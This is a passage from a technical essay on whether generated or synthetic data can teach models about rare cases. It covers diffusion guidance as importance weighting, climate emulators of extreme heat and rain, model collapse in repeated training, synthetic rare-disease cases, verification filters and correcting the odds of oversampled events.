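where π(x) is high for images that the developer tends to keep and low for the others, scaled so that its average over the pool is 1. In terms of probability densities, with g for the generator and q for the surviving images, this is q(x) = π(x) · g(x). So π is the ratio q/g, which is an importance weight. Pruning a pool of generated images does the same job as reweighting a log of real ones.

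Throwing most of the pool away is wasteful, and a diffusion model offers a shortcut. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture emerges. At each step it follows the *score*, ∇ log g(x), which is the direction of change that makes the picture more probable under g. To sample from q instead, it needs the score of q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

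log q(x) = log g(x) + log π(x)

∇ log q(x) = ∇ log g(x) + ∇ log π(x)

The generator already computes the first term. Guidance adds the second term at every step, which makes the generator produce images from the pruned distribution directly, without a pool to select from. The formula shows that guidance approximates selection from an unlimited pool.

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues wanted images that their classifier found confusing, so they made log π proportional to the *entropy* of the classifier's predictions. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it considers every category equally likely. If log π equals the entropy plus a constant, an extra 2 units of entropy multiplies an image's probability, relative to an ordinary draw, by e², or about 7.4. The method is approximate because a half-finished picture is mostly noise, so at each step the software estimates the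 finished picture and computes its entropy.

Training alternates with generation. The classifier learns from an initial set of generated images until its accuracy on a small set of real photographs stops improving. The generator then makes new images that are hard for the current classifier, and training resumes on the larger set. The hard cases change as training continues. For school buses, the early additions had odd colours, and later ones had unusual shapes and viewpoints.

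On a 100-category version of ImageNet, 400,000 images made this way gave the same accuracy as 3 million generated all at once. On the full 1,000 categories, 640,000 did better than 13 million. A guided image took 1.82 times as long to make as an ordinary one, but pruning a pool to reach similar accuracy took about five times as much computing as guidance. Pushing either method too far did harm, probably because the most confusing images are often badly made.

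Longer training runs on all 1,000 categories allow a comparison with real images. The "hard photographs" below are real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | Art and other renditions | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real | 82.6% | 32.5% | 44.6% | 29.4% |
| 64 million generated, no feedback | 54.0% | 32.4% | 52.5% | 9.4% |
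| 9.1 million generated with feedback | 55.1% | 36.0% | 57.2% | 13.4% |

The classifier trained on generated images did better than the one trained on real images at recognizing sketches and artistic renditions, but much worse on photographs, including the hard ones. It probably did better on sketches and renditions because ImageNet, the real training set, consists mostly of photographs, while Stable Diffusion had also learned from drawings and paintings on the web. Those test images were outside the distribution of the real training set but well inside the generator's. To show that generation itself helped, the study would have needed a third classifier trained on real drawings retrieved from LAION-2B.

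Guidance multiplies the generator's distribution g(x) by a weight π(x), so it can't produce anything to which the generator gives zero probability. Strictly speaking, a diffusion model gives every possible picture some tiny probability, because the noise it starts from can take any value. But far from its training data, those probabilities are accidents of the network's design, and strong guidance toward such pictures mostly produces errors.

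Climate scientists use similar methods. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers an *emulator*, a fast imitation of a climate model, towards days that are both extremely hot and extremely dry. The emulator rarely produces such days without steering. Steering finds them faster, but it finds only days that the emulator could already have produced.

### Data the developer does not have

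Defenders of generation reply first that the inequality compares S with the data the generator learned from, which is usually much more than the developer owns. Let E be any extra source that shapes the generated examples. The chain then starts from D and E together, and the limit becomes

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; E | D)

The last term is the information in E that D lacks. Li and colleagues call a process *information-open* if this term is above zero. Waymo's world model is information-open if the general video used to train it contains information about floods that the fleet's logs do not.

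By the same test, the feedback in Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' method adds almost no new information. The entropy comes from a classifier trained only on generated images, so it can direct the generator towards useful images but supplies no new facts about them. After training begins, the only outside influence is the small set of real photographs used to decide when to generate more.

E can also be a person or program that rejects wrong examples, as long as its standard stays fixed. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge chatbot answers, using its own earlier judgments as training data. It became stricter each round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. A hydrologist's review of generated floods would be an outside check, but a filter trained on the same generator's floods would not.

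A generator trained on broader data can supply some of what a small dataset lacks. Geng and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion, which had seen far more aircraft than their small labelled dataset contained. Adding its generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, but adding the original images it was trained on raised accuracy much more.

A developer may be unable to get the original data because a company keeps it secret or because privacy law forbids sharing it, as with medical scans. Geng and colleagues accept that generated data is then a reasonable way to extract some of the information. The developer would otherwise have no examples, so 3.8 points is a gain. This argument is weaker for a company that controls both the generator and its training data, since it could search the data directly.

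A developer who uses someone else's generator should still ask how many real examples it was trained on. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* proves that generated examples never hold more Fisher information than the sample used to train the generator. If a generator learned about floods from ten recordings, a million of its flood scenes contain at most as much evidence as those ten recordings. If some of the ten came from the developer's own logs, the scenes give the developer even less new evidence.

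### New combinations of known parts

A second reply is that a generator can combine familiar things in ways that nobody has recorded. If it has learned about floods from river footage and about San Antonio from dry-weather driving, it may be able to show a flooded street in San Antonio. Geng and colleagues themselves suggest that the most promising use for generators is producing combinations that are rare or missing in the original data, where retrieval would find little or nothing. They cite research suggesting that image generators may be better at combining concepts than classifiers trained on the same data.

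This does not violate the inequality, because a dataset with no flooded streets can still hold information about them if it shows how water behaves and what streets look like. The generator works out what that information implies about flooded streets.

The best test so far comes from climate research. Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues (2026), in *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning*, ran a simple physics-based climate model called PlaSim for 100,000 simulated years and trained emulators on only 100 of them. They can check the emulators' rare events against those in the rest of the simulation, which the emulators never saw. A heatwave that occurs once in 2,000 years has about a 5% chance of appearing in a given 100 years, but about 46 such heatwaves should occur in 92,000 years.

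Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, ran two emulators for 92,000 years and compared the results with 92,000 unseen years from PlaSim. The emulators produced heatwaves far rarer than any that 100 years would normally contain. Over France, the weather patterns behind the hundred most extreme heatwaves were much like those in PlaSim. So a learned generator can produce events more extreme than those in its training data and still get them broadly right.

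The frequencies were less reliable. One emulator consistently made extremes too weak, which Wikner and colleagues trace to its difficulty with fine detail. Both had seasonal errors, apparently because their training data left out soil moisture, and dry soil makes heatwaves worse. After a simple correction to the mean and spread of temperatures, the emulators estimated rare heatwaves better than *extreme value theory*, the usual statistical method for extending a short record.

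Other emulators also represent the soil poorly. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that summer land temperatures in three emulators lost nearly all connection with their starting values within 8 days, compared with 11 or 12 days in their training data. The two emulators trained on a physics-based model also reproduced its tendency to produce too many hot days. They lost some of the information in their source and did not correct its errors, as the inequality would predict.

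Wikner and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the FourCastNet experiment, in which models trained without strong cyclones could not forecast any. Two differences may explain this. Heatwaves probably develop from fairly ordinary conditions, such as a high-pressure system that stays over dry ground, so a century of normal weather includes most of those conditions. Strong cyclones depend on a feedback between wind and ocean heat that is only faint in weaker storms. Also, 100 years of PlaSim includes whatever heatwaves happened to occur, while the cyclone experiment removed every storm above a certain strength. Nobody has run both tests on the same model, so these explanations are guesses.

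There is much less evidence for pictures of roads. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) shows that the image generator FLUX.1 can draw a boat trailer or an upside-down crashed car as a dashboard camera would see it, but it gives only sample pictures and doesn't test whether they help a driving system. FLUX.1's training data is not public, so the crashed cars may not be new combinations. Its pictures also made poor training data in Adamkiewicz and colleagues' tests, where an object detector trained on them scored 6.5 out of 100, little more than half the score with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

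Combining elements of the training data into a new scene works best when the elements don't change one another. A cow on a motorway looks much like a cow in a field, so a generator that can draw cows and motorways needs little else to draw them together. A car in deep water is harder to generate from recordings of shallow water, because at some depth the car starts to float. Even a thousand such recordings would show more spray and lower speeds as the water rose, but would not indicate the depth at which the tyres lose contact with the road.

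### Equations as an outside source

An engineer can estimate that depth without any recordings. A watertight car weighing 2,000 kg, with an underside of 8 square metres, floats once the water reaches 25 cm above the underside, because 8 × 0.25 cubic metres of water also weighs 2,000 kg. Real cars leak and have wheels, so the true figure differs, but the estimate is much better than a guess. The equation counts as E in the inequality, because it comes from centuries of physical observations that are not in the developer's dataset.

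That makes equations the strongest reply to the objection, and weather researchers have begun to test it. In *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, an abstract for a 2026 physics meeting, Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago, one of the researchers behind the FourCastNet experiment, describes a method that joins an AI emulator to a physics-based model. The physics-based model is slow, so it would take far too long to run it until a gray swan turned up. The method therefore uses *rare-event sampling*:

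1. Start many runs of the physics-based model.
2. Stop them at intervals and use the emulator to score how likely each one is to lead to an extreme event.
3. Drop runs with low scores, copy those with high scores, and continue.

The emulator affects only which runs continue, and every event still obeys the physics-based model's equations. The emulator's errors on gray swans can therefore waste computing time but not corrupt the examples. According to the abstract, the method finds very rare events with a fraction of the computation that direct sampling needs, and its estimates of their frequency closely match those from long simulations. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) is the full paper on this part of the method.

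According to the abstract, a few such events can then be enough to retrain an AI model to forecast gray swans accurately. A press release about the same group's work, published as Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026), gives the number as "as few as five". If that holds up, it is far fewer than the millions of images needed above. This may be because the AI model has already learned how weather works in general and has to learn only that storms can be more extreme than it would have predicted. Similarly, the first 120 simulated deer produced most of the improvement in Beery and colleagues' experiment.

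But for the retraining result, neither the abstract nor the press release gives error rates, the number of test events or the effect on ordinary forecasts, and the group does not seem to have published a full paper on this part of the work. If the test events came from the same physics-based model as the training events, rather than from the real atmosphere, that model's equations would be right by definition and the test could not reveal errors in them.

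No historical dataset contains the rainfall of a climate three degrees warmer. Physics-based climate models can simulate it, but the ones that are practical to run make heavy rain too weak. In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) tested whether a correction learned from the past would hold in a warmer future. They trained an emulator on one such model's simulations of past and future climates, then briefly retrained it on a more accurate source covering only 1950 to 2015.

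Future rainfall cannot be observed, so a second, much finer climate model stood in for the real world. The emulator was given one of that model's historical runs and then had to reproduce the model's rainfall for 2080 to 2100. By then the simulated climate was more than 3 °C warmer, and the wettest day of the year had about 30% more rain.

The retrained emulator matched the finer model's rainfall over land, including the heaviest falls. In the tropics, rain on the wettest day of the year rose by 7.7% per degree of warming in the retrained emulator, 6.6% in the finer model and 3% in the original, coarser model. The researchers limited the retraining to 2,500 steps, compared with about 100,000 for the initial training, so that the emulator would not lose what it had learned about warming.

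The emulator needed both sources. The coarse model supplied the trend of heavy rain getting heavier as the climate warms, and the historical run corrected how heavy it is. The emulator also kept some of the coarse model's faults. Its map of where extreme rain increases most still looked like the coarse model's, because the historical data contained little information about that pattern. It also sometimes produced rainfall well beyond anything in its training data, which Bouabid and colleagues attribute to diffusion models being unreliable where training examples are scarce.

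So the equations supplied something the historical data lacked, in a test where the right answer was known. The test covered one emulator and one pair of climate models, and its "real world" was itself a simulation.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No study has compared all the options on the same events. Geng and colleagues compared retrieval with generation where the original data contained many examples. Wikner and colleagues tested what an emulator can produce beyond its training data, but did not train another model on the results. The retraining work used events simulated with physics-based models and did not test retrieval. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, finds comparatively little evidence on whether learned weather models extrapolate.

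The difficulty is that a real gray swan leaves nothing to test against. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* makes the general point that developers can check whether added synthetic data helps only if they have enough representative test data. A long simulation gets round this. An experimenter could treat the 100,000 years of PlaSim as the real world, and give a forecasting model 100 years of it after removing the strongest heatwaves. Another 10,000 years would serve as the archive, playing the part that LAION-2B played for images. The experimenter would then train the forecasting model in each of these ways, with the same computing budget, and test it on strong heatwaves from the remaining years:

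| Training data | Source of extra heatwaves |
|---|---|
| 100 years, reweighted | None |
| 100 years plus retrieved events | Real events found in the archive |
| 100 years plus generated events | An emulator trained on the archive, with guidance towards heatwaves |
| 100 years plus simulated events | A few runs of a different physics-based model |

The last row uses a different physics-based model so that its equations are imperfect, as they would be in practice.

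The experimenter should run the whole experiment twice. In the first round, the archive keeps its strong heatwaves, which repeats the comparison of Geng and colleagues. In the second, the experimenter also removes them from the archive, so retrieval has none to return. If the generated events still improve forecasts of strong heatwaves in the second round, the emulator has extracted something useful from weaker ones. If only the simulated events help, the missing information has to come from the simulator's equations.

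Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, describe training one AI model on a detailed simulation of rainfall over western Europe and a second on the same simulation with the heaviest rain masked out. They plan to compare how often each model produces extreme rain with how often the original simulation does, but their conference abstract gives no results. The design would show whether the second model can produce rain heavier than any in its training data, though not whether such rain is useful as training data.

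An equivalent test for driving would start with a large collection of captioned video. The experimenter would remove every flooded road but keep the rivers, flooded fields and dry roads, then train a generator on the remaining video and prompt it for flooded roads. One driving system would train on the generated scenes and another on the real clips that show floods and roads separately. The experimenter would then test both on real recordings of flooded streets. Removing every flooded road would take some care, since captions often don't mention water in the background. Training a video generator from scratch is also expensive, so a small version with still images is a more likely first step.

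## Whether generated rare cases are accurate enough to learn from

A generator can have the right information and still get the details wrong, as Stable Diffusion did with aircraft engines and wheels. Such errors are more likely in rare cases, where a learned generator has had the fewest examples. They are also harder to notice, because developers have few real examples to compare with the generated ones.

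Suppose a generator learns what a rare genetic condition looks like from photographs of four patients. If one in five patients with the condition has an unusually small jaw, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that none of the four has one. The generator would then draw every patient with an ordinary jaw, and a reviewer who compared its pictures with the four photographs would not notice the error.

Many generators also start from random numbers that follow a bell curve, which seldom yields extreme values. Gu and colleagues describe designs that get around this. One uses a distribution with more extreme values. Another, ExGAN, fits a standard formula to the most extreme events in the data and then generates events of a chosen rarity, such as very heavy rainfall. Under that formula, the chance that an event above a threshold μ also exceeds a higher level x is

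(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ controls how slowly large events become rare. If σ is 10 mm of rain, about one in 1,000 of the storms above the threshold will exceed it by 100 mm when ξ is 0.1, but about one in 100 when ξ is 0.3. With 30 storms to fit, the typical error in ξ is about 0.2, so the data can't tell these two cases apart. A better design makes a generator produce more extremes, but it still has to guess what they are like from very few.

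### Repeated training on generated data

Errors build up when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. This can happen by accident, as generated text and images spread across the web and into hospital records. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this buildup of errors *model collapse* and found that it affects rare cases first.

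Part of their theory concerns an ideal generator that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose it learns from the 1,000 road records in the first example, ten of which show a shallow flood, and draws 1,000 new ones at random. It will produce about ten floods, but by chance it may produce 7 or 13. A second generator trained on a set with seven floods will treat 0.7% as the true rate, so the number has no tendency to return to ten. If a set happens to contain no floods, no later generator will produce one. The chance of losing all the floods within ten generations is about 18%. For a case that starts with a single record, the chance is about 84%. If the process goes on long enough, every record will show the same kind of road, and there is a 90% chance that it will be a dry one.

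Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it further on real text, had it write a continuation of each passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on real text scored 34 on real test passages, and training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed a random 10% of the original text into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

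The theory assumes that each generation's output replaces the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if generated data accumulates alongside the real data. In the road example, the ten real floods would stay in the training set. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted even when real and generated data were mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data.

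The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Accumulating data can stop errors from growing without limit, and some researchers consider that enough to avoid collapse. Under a stricter standard, a model has collapsed if it is worse than the first model, which learned only from real data. The stricter standard suits rare cases better, provided that the developer measures errors on those cases instead of the average error across all cases.

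### Chest X-ray reports

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran a similar loop on medical records. They trained the language model GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports, then trained a new copy on the reports it generated, continuing for four generations. The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Generated reports still mentioned common findings such as pneumonia and enlarged hearts, but masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample.

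In another experiment, the X-rays were real and only the reports the model learned from were generated, but the model's reports still got worse. The rate at which they declared "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The individual numbers are somewhat uncertain because the published figures for collapsed lungs conflict. In one analysis, detection falls from 82% to 30%, while in another the model reports a collapsed lung in 95% of all images.

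The researchers then tried three remedies on a smaller set of 5,000 reports per generation. The table shows the results after four generations. The model trained only on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 211.5 | 62 |
| Generated only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 | 84 |
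| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |

Generating more reports made the models worse at predicting real ones. Keeping 25% real data almost solved the problem as measured by perplexity, and raising the real share to 75% lowered perplexity further, to 6.2. But perplexity is an average, and the models with 25% real data still wrote reports with fewer than 100 different words, compared with several thousand in the originals, so they would be useless as a source of rare findings.

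A careful developer who needed examples of deep floods would avoid such a loop by generating them once and keeping the real data. But generated examples can be poor training data even without a loop. He and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 generated ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers trained on generated X-rays scored 0.13 lower on lung lesions and 0.08 lower on fractures. Adding 4,000 generated X-rays to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance.

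### Two studies of rare diseases

The strongest evidence that generated rare cases can be useful comes from RaDaR, a language model for diagnosing rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained it on 49,170 real case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. They made about 30 synthetic cases for each disease, as follows:

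1. Pick up to three of the disease's frequent symptoms from Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases.
2. Add other listed symptoms, each with a probability based on how often patients have it.
3. Make some symptoms vaguer, swap in a few from similar diseases and sometimes drop others, to imitate incomplete records.
4. Have GPT-4o write a case description without telling it the disease.
5. Tell GPT-4o the disease and have it correct anything unreasonable.

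The researchers tested the synthetic cases by training a smaller model on real reports alone, on synthetic cases alone, and on both. They counted an answer as correct if the right disease was among the model's five suggestions. Accuracy was 37.58% with real reports alone and 39.08% with synthetic cases alone. Adding synthetic cases to the real reports helped most where real reports were missing, raising accuracy by 7.31 points on diseases that had none in the training data. It also raised accuracy by 7.32 points on diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. The real reports covered 3.5% of these diseases, and the combined data covered 32.84%.

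The experiment compared a patchy real dataset with a broad, even synthetic one, and training on the synthetic one gave slightly better results. This does not show that a synthetic case is as good as a real one of the same disease. The researchers set aside up to three real reports of each disease for testing, so diseases with three or fewer reports had none left for training. The test also included each disease at most three times, which favours a training set with equal numbers of each.

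The synthetic cases contain information that the reports lack, because Orphanet's symptom lists include medical knowledge from outside the dataset. But the method depends on those lists, and nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from the training set because nobody has recorded their typical symptoms in a usable form. The procedure also draws most symptoms independently. If two symptoms always occur together and appear in half of all patients, independent draws will give both to only a quarter of the cases and just one to another half. GPT-4o's corrections may catch some of these errors.

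Accuracy kept rising, but slowly, as the researchers increased the number of synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30. According to their fitted curve, accuracy rose by about a third over that range.

The researchers also ran a randomised trial of the full RaDaR model, in which 76 doctors each diagnosed five cases. Doctors with RaDaR and internet search got 49% right, compared with 28% for those with internet search alone. But when doctors using RaDaR were wrong, they were highly confident 66% of the time, compared with 27% in the other group. The trial did not separate the effect of the synthetic data from that of the real reports.

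Results were much weaker for children's faces, where there was no reference database to draw on. In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained six image networks to recognise 103 rare genetic conditions. An image generator, adapted to a few real photographs of each condition, made 100 pictures per condition. The researchers ranked these by similarity to the real patients and trained on the top 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 or 10,000. All tests used real photographs, and random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

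| Network | Real photographs only | Best result with generated pictures only | 10,000 generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 6.9% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| DenseNet | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| FaceNet | 9.9% | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| VGG | 11.7% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Swin-T | 14.3% | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| CLIP | 3.1% | 10.6% | 5.3% |

Training on generated pictures clearly beat training on real photographs for two networks, roughly tied for one and did worse for the other three. The accuracies in the middle column are also biased upward, because each is the best of five dataset sizes, chosen using the test results. No network got more than 16% right with any data, so even results "comparable to real data" were poor.

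Accuracy fell for every network when the last 2,000 pictures were added, and DenseNet's fell by more than half. Feng and colleagues suspect that the lowest-ranked pictures were less representative of the conditions. If so, a minority of bad examples can undo the benefit of the rest.

### Photographs with rare classes

Experiments on ordinary photographs show more clearly which methods work, because plenty of real photographs are available for testing. In *ChimeraLoRA*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) started with four real images per class and added 500 generated ones. Their method and the rival methods they tested all used the real images to steer Stable Diffusion towards each class before generating any images.

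A classifier trained on four real images per class averaged 71.8% accuracy over nine datasets. Many of the earlier methods did worse than this classifier on individual datasets, despite having 504 images per class. One of them, DataDream, lowered accuracy on satellite images by 11.3 points. Kim and colleagues' own method did better on average but was less accurate than the classifier trained on four real images on textures and food. Two of the earlier methods became less accurate on aircraft and satellite images as the number of generated images grew.

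Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to a trade-off. Adapting the generator to one photograph at a time gives accurate but nearly identical pictures, while adapting it to all four at once gives more variety but loses detail. Their method trains one shared component on all four photographs and a separate component on each, then blends the separate components in random proportions for each new picture.

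Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Objects*, addressed another source of error. If all five photographs of a bird show it on water, the generator may learn to treat the water as part of the bird. They had a captioning model describe the background and pose in each photograph, trained the generator with those descriptions, and then generated images of each class with backgrounds and poses from the whole dataset. In a test on aircraft, this gave 73.8% accuracy, compared with 64.4% when they used only backgrounds and poses from the same class.

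Both groups also tested datasets with many images of some classes and few of others. The table shows accuracy before and after they added generated images.

| Dataset | Rare classes, real only | Rare classes, with generated images | Common classes, real only | Common classes, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (Kim and colleagues) | 13.6% | 51.3% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Textures (Kim and colleagues) | 46.7% | 56.6% | 86.5% | 80.2% |
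| Birds (Yang and colleagues) | 17.8% | 53.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% |
| Flowers (Yang and colleagues) | 60.7% | 83.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Some of these large gains probably come from balancing the number of images per class rather than from new information in the generated images. In satellite image classification, DataDream's generated images lowered accuracy when every class had four real images, but raised accuracy on the rare classes from 13.6% to 48.7% when the other classes had hundreds. Neither group's main comparison includes training on real images with the rare classes reweighted, which would show how much of the gain is possible without a generator.

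The rare classes in these datasets are rare only because the researchers removed most of their images. Stable Diffusion was probably trained on many web photographs of the same birds and flowers, but on few of children with a particular genetic condition, which may be why the results for faces were so much worse.

### What checks can miss

The simplest safeguard is to base the generated pictures on real examples, as the two groups did with their four or five photographs. This keeps the pictures close to the real class, but it can't add a feature that none of the examples show, like the small jaw. It can also copy incidental details from the examples, like the water behind the bird.

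Another safeguard is to have a person or program reject bad examples. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that training on a verified subset of synthetic data can work much better than training on unverified synthetic data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written dataset. The benefit depends on the checker's knowledge. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple statistical model in which a checker accepts or rejects each generated example and the next generator is trained on the accepted ones. They proved that, with enough examples, repeated rounds move the generator towards whatever the checker treats as correct.

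Suppose a car stalls in 30 cm of water, but the first generator shows it stalling at 25 cm and the reviewer believes the figure is 40 cm. If each round closes 30% of the gap between generator and reviewer, the second generator will show 29.5 cm, which is almost right. The next two will show 32.7 cm and 34.9 cm, and later ones will approach 40 cm, which is twice as far from the truth as the original 25 cm. A developer who stopped after one round would conclude that the reviews were making the generator more accurate.

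*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that, in tests on mathematical reasoning, models trained on a constant number of filtered examples per round first improved and then got worse. Increasing the number each round usually kept them improving for longer.

Yi and colleagues also tested a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of checking, its pictures were nearly as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000. But the checker had learned from 60,000 real images, and checkers trained on fewer images improved the generator less or not at all. A developer with only ten examples of floods would not have enough data to train a comparable checker.

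Automatic filters also tend to remove unusual examples. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of pictures for each digit separately, because otherwise most of the pictures kept would have been of easy digits. But the checker was still more likely to reject variants that the generator found hard to draw. If 5% of generated floods show fast-moving water, and those scenes are a tenth as likely to pass the filter, they will make up only about 0.5% of what remains. He and colleagues' filter kept the generated reports most similar to real ones. Applied to the road records, such a filter would probably remove the deep floods first, because nothing in the log resembles them. He and colleagues partly offset this bias by giving priority to the most unusual real reports.

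Expert reviewers can recognise a rare case that a similarity filter would reject, but they need time. When two doctors corrected 100 generated discharge summaries, they rewrote on average 87.6% of the text from the third and fourth generations. He and colleagues warn that a doctor in a hurry could still miss errors in fluent, confident text. Checking cases against written rules is quicker, but it catches only the errors that someone anticipated. For example, a rule about how sharply a car can turn will reject an impossible path, but it won't detect that water in the scene fails to reflect the headlights.

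How failed examples are handled also matters. Chen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, diagnose every case in their training data. When it got one wrong, they told it the answer and had it reason again, so a synthetic case that did not fit its disease could stay in the data.

The most direct check is to test the finished system only on real rare cases, which catches harmful errors in the generated data whatever their cause. But there are few such cases. If a system gets 10 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could be from about 30% to 70%. Measuring it to within five points takes about 400 cases, and cases used for testing can't be used for training. The underlying language model may also have been trained on published cases. Chen and colleagues could not rule this out for their public test cases, so they also tested RaDaR on private records from four hospitals.

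Researchers can get a larger test by treating a common class as if it were rare, as Beery and colleagues did with deer. This is a good way to compare methods, but only if the generator has not already seen many examples of the class. Ensuring this for a ready-made image generator would mean retraining it from scratch without the class.

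## How to oversample rare cases without losing their true frequency

Training on too many generated floods can make a model overestimate how often floods occur, even if every example is flawless. A warning system trained on equal numbers of flooded and dry roads will raise far too many alarms on streets where one scene in 10,000 shows a flood, because its outputs reflect the fifty-fifty mix. A developer can keep the extra flood examples and correct for their inflated frequency, provided they know how far they changed the mix.

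### Correcting the odds

The correction works on *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a flood in a particular scene are the product of two numbers: the overall odds of a flood, and how many times more common such a scene is among floods than among dry roads. Oversampling changes only the overall odds, so the developer can swap in the true ones:

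corrected odds = model's odds × (true overall odds) / (overall odds in training)

With balanced training, the overall odds of the rare case were 1. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, the true overall odds are 1/9,999. An output of 0.9, which is odds of 9, therefore becomes odds of 9 × 1/9,999, or about 0.0009. The corrected probability is also about 0.0009, because odds and probability are almost equal at values this small.

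Counting scenes gives the same answer. A million scenes contain 100 floods. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for ten of these floods, or 10%. If 0.9 is the correct flood probability in the balanced mix, the model gives that output for dry scenes at a ninth of that rate, 1.1%, or about 11,110 of the 999,900 dry scenes. So only ten of the roughly 11,120 scenes with this output are floods.

The decision to brake should be based on the corrected probability. In the earlier example, a needless hard brake did 1 unit of harm. If driving into a flood does 1,000 units, braking reduces expected harm when the true probability of a flood is above about 0.001, which corresponds to an output of 0.91 from the balanced model. If driving into a flood does 100,000 units, the car should brake at any output above 0.09.

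The developer can also change the assumed rate without retraining. If one scene in 100 is flooded during a storm, the same output of 0.9 means a probability of about 0.08. But the method only works with a model that outputs probabilities. If a planner outputs only a path, the developer has no probability to correct and has to look for over-caution in how the car drives.

### When the correction fails

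The odds correction assumes that generated floods look like real ones. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Models for Solar Flare Forecasting*, split the importance weight of a generated example in a way that makes this assumption visible:

p(x, y) / q(x, y) = [p(y) / q(y)] × [p(x | y) / q(x | y)]

Here y is the label, such as "flood", x is the scene, p is the real distribution and q is the generated one. The odds correction uses only the first factor, which compares how often floods occur. The second factor compares what floods look like, and equals 1 everywhere only if generated flood scenes have the same distribution as real ones.

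Suppose the generator sets 90% of its floods at night, while real floods are split evenly between night and day. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model's only input is the time of day.

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real floods | 50% | 50% |
| Share of generated floods | 90% | 10% |
| Share of dry roads | 10% | 90% |
| Model's output after balanced training | 0.9 | 0.1 |
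| Output after the odds correction | 0.0009 | 0.000011 |
| True probability of a flood | 0.0005 | 0.000056 |

The corrected model overstates the risk at night and understates it fivefold by day. Multiplying by the second factor, which is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for daytime floods, would fix both errors. If the generator had made no daytime floods, the model's daytime output would be zero, and multiplying could not correct it.

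Overconfidence also breaks the correction. If a network outputs 0.999 where 0.9 would be right, the corrected probability is 0.09 instead of 0.0009. Long training makes overconfidence more likely because it keeps increasing the margins, which pushes outputs towards 0 and 1. Checking the correction takes a lot of real data. If the true probability is 0.0009, a developer needs about 11,000 real scenes with the same network output to expect ten floods.

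Tian and colleagues applied the full weight to solar flares, of which strong ones are rare. They trained a generator on about 75,000 records from 2010 to 2021 and had it over-represent strong flares. They then fitted a simple forecasting model to a small set of real records from autumn 2023, adding some of the generated ones. With about 250 real records alone, the average squared error on later data was 8.30. It fell to 2.00 when they accepted generated records at random, and to 0.28 when they accepted them in proportion to their estimated weights, which on average has the same effect as weighting them.

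The improvement is less impressive than it looks. On the scale used, always predicting the average would score about 1 if the test period resembled the earlier years, so the model fitted to real records alone was very poor. A developer with the 75,000 records could also have fitted the forecasting model to them directly, but the comparison omits that option.

Tian and colleagues also measured how much slightly wrong weights increase error, in a simulation where they knew the right ones. Moving every weight a fifth of the way towards 1 raised the error from 0.248 to 0.274. Noise that no model could remove accounted for about 0.25, so nearly all the avoidable error came from the weights.

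### Measuring a failure rate

Testers face the same problem when they want to know how often a system fails. If the failure probability is P, then N random tests estimate it with a relative standard error of

√((1 − P) / (N · P))

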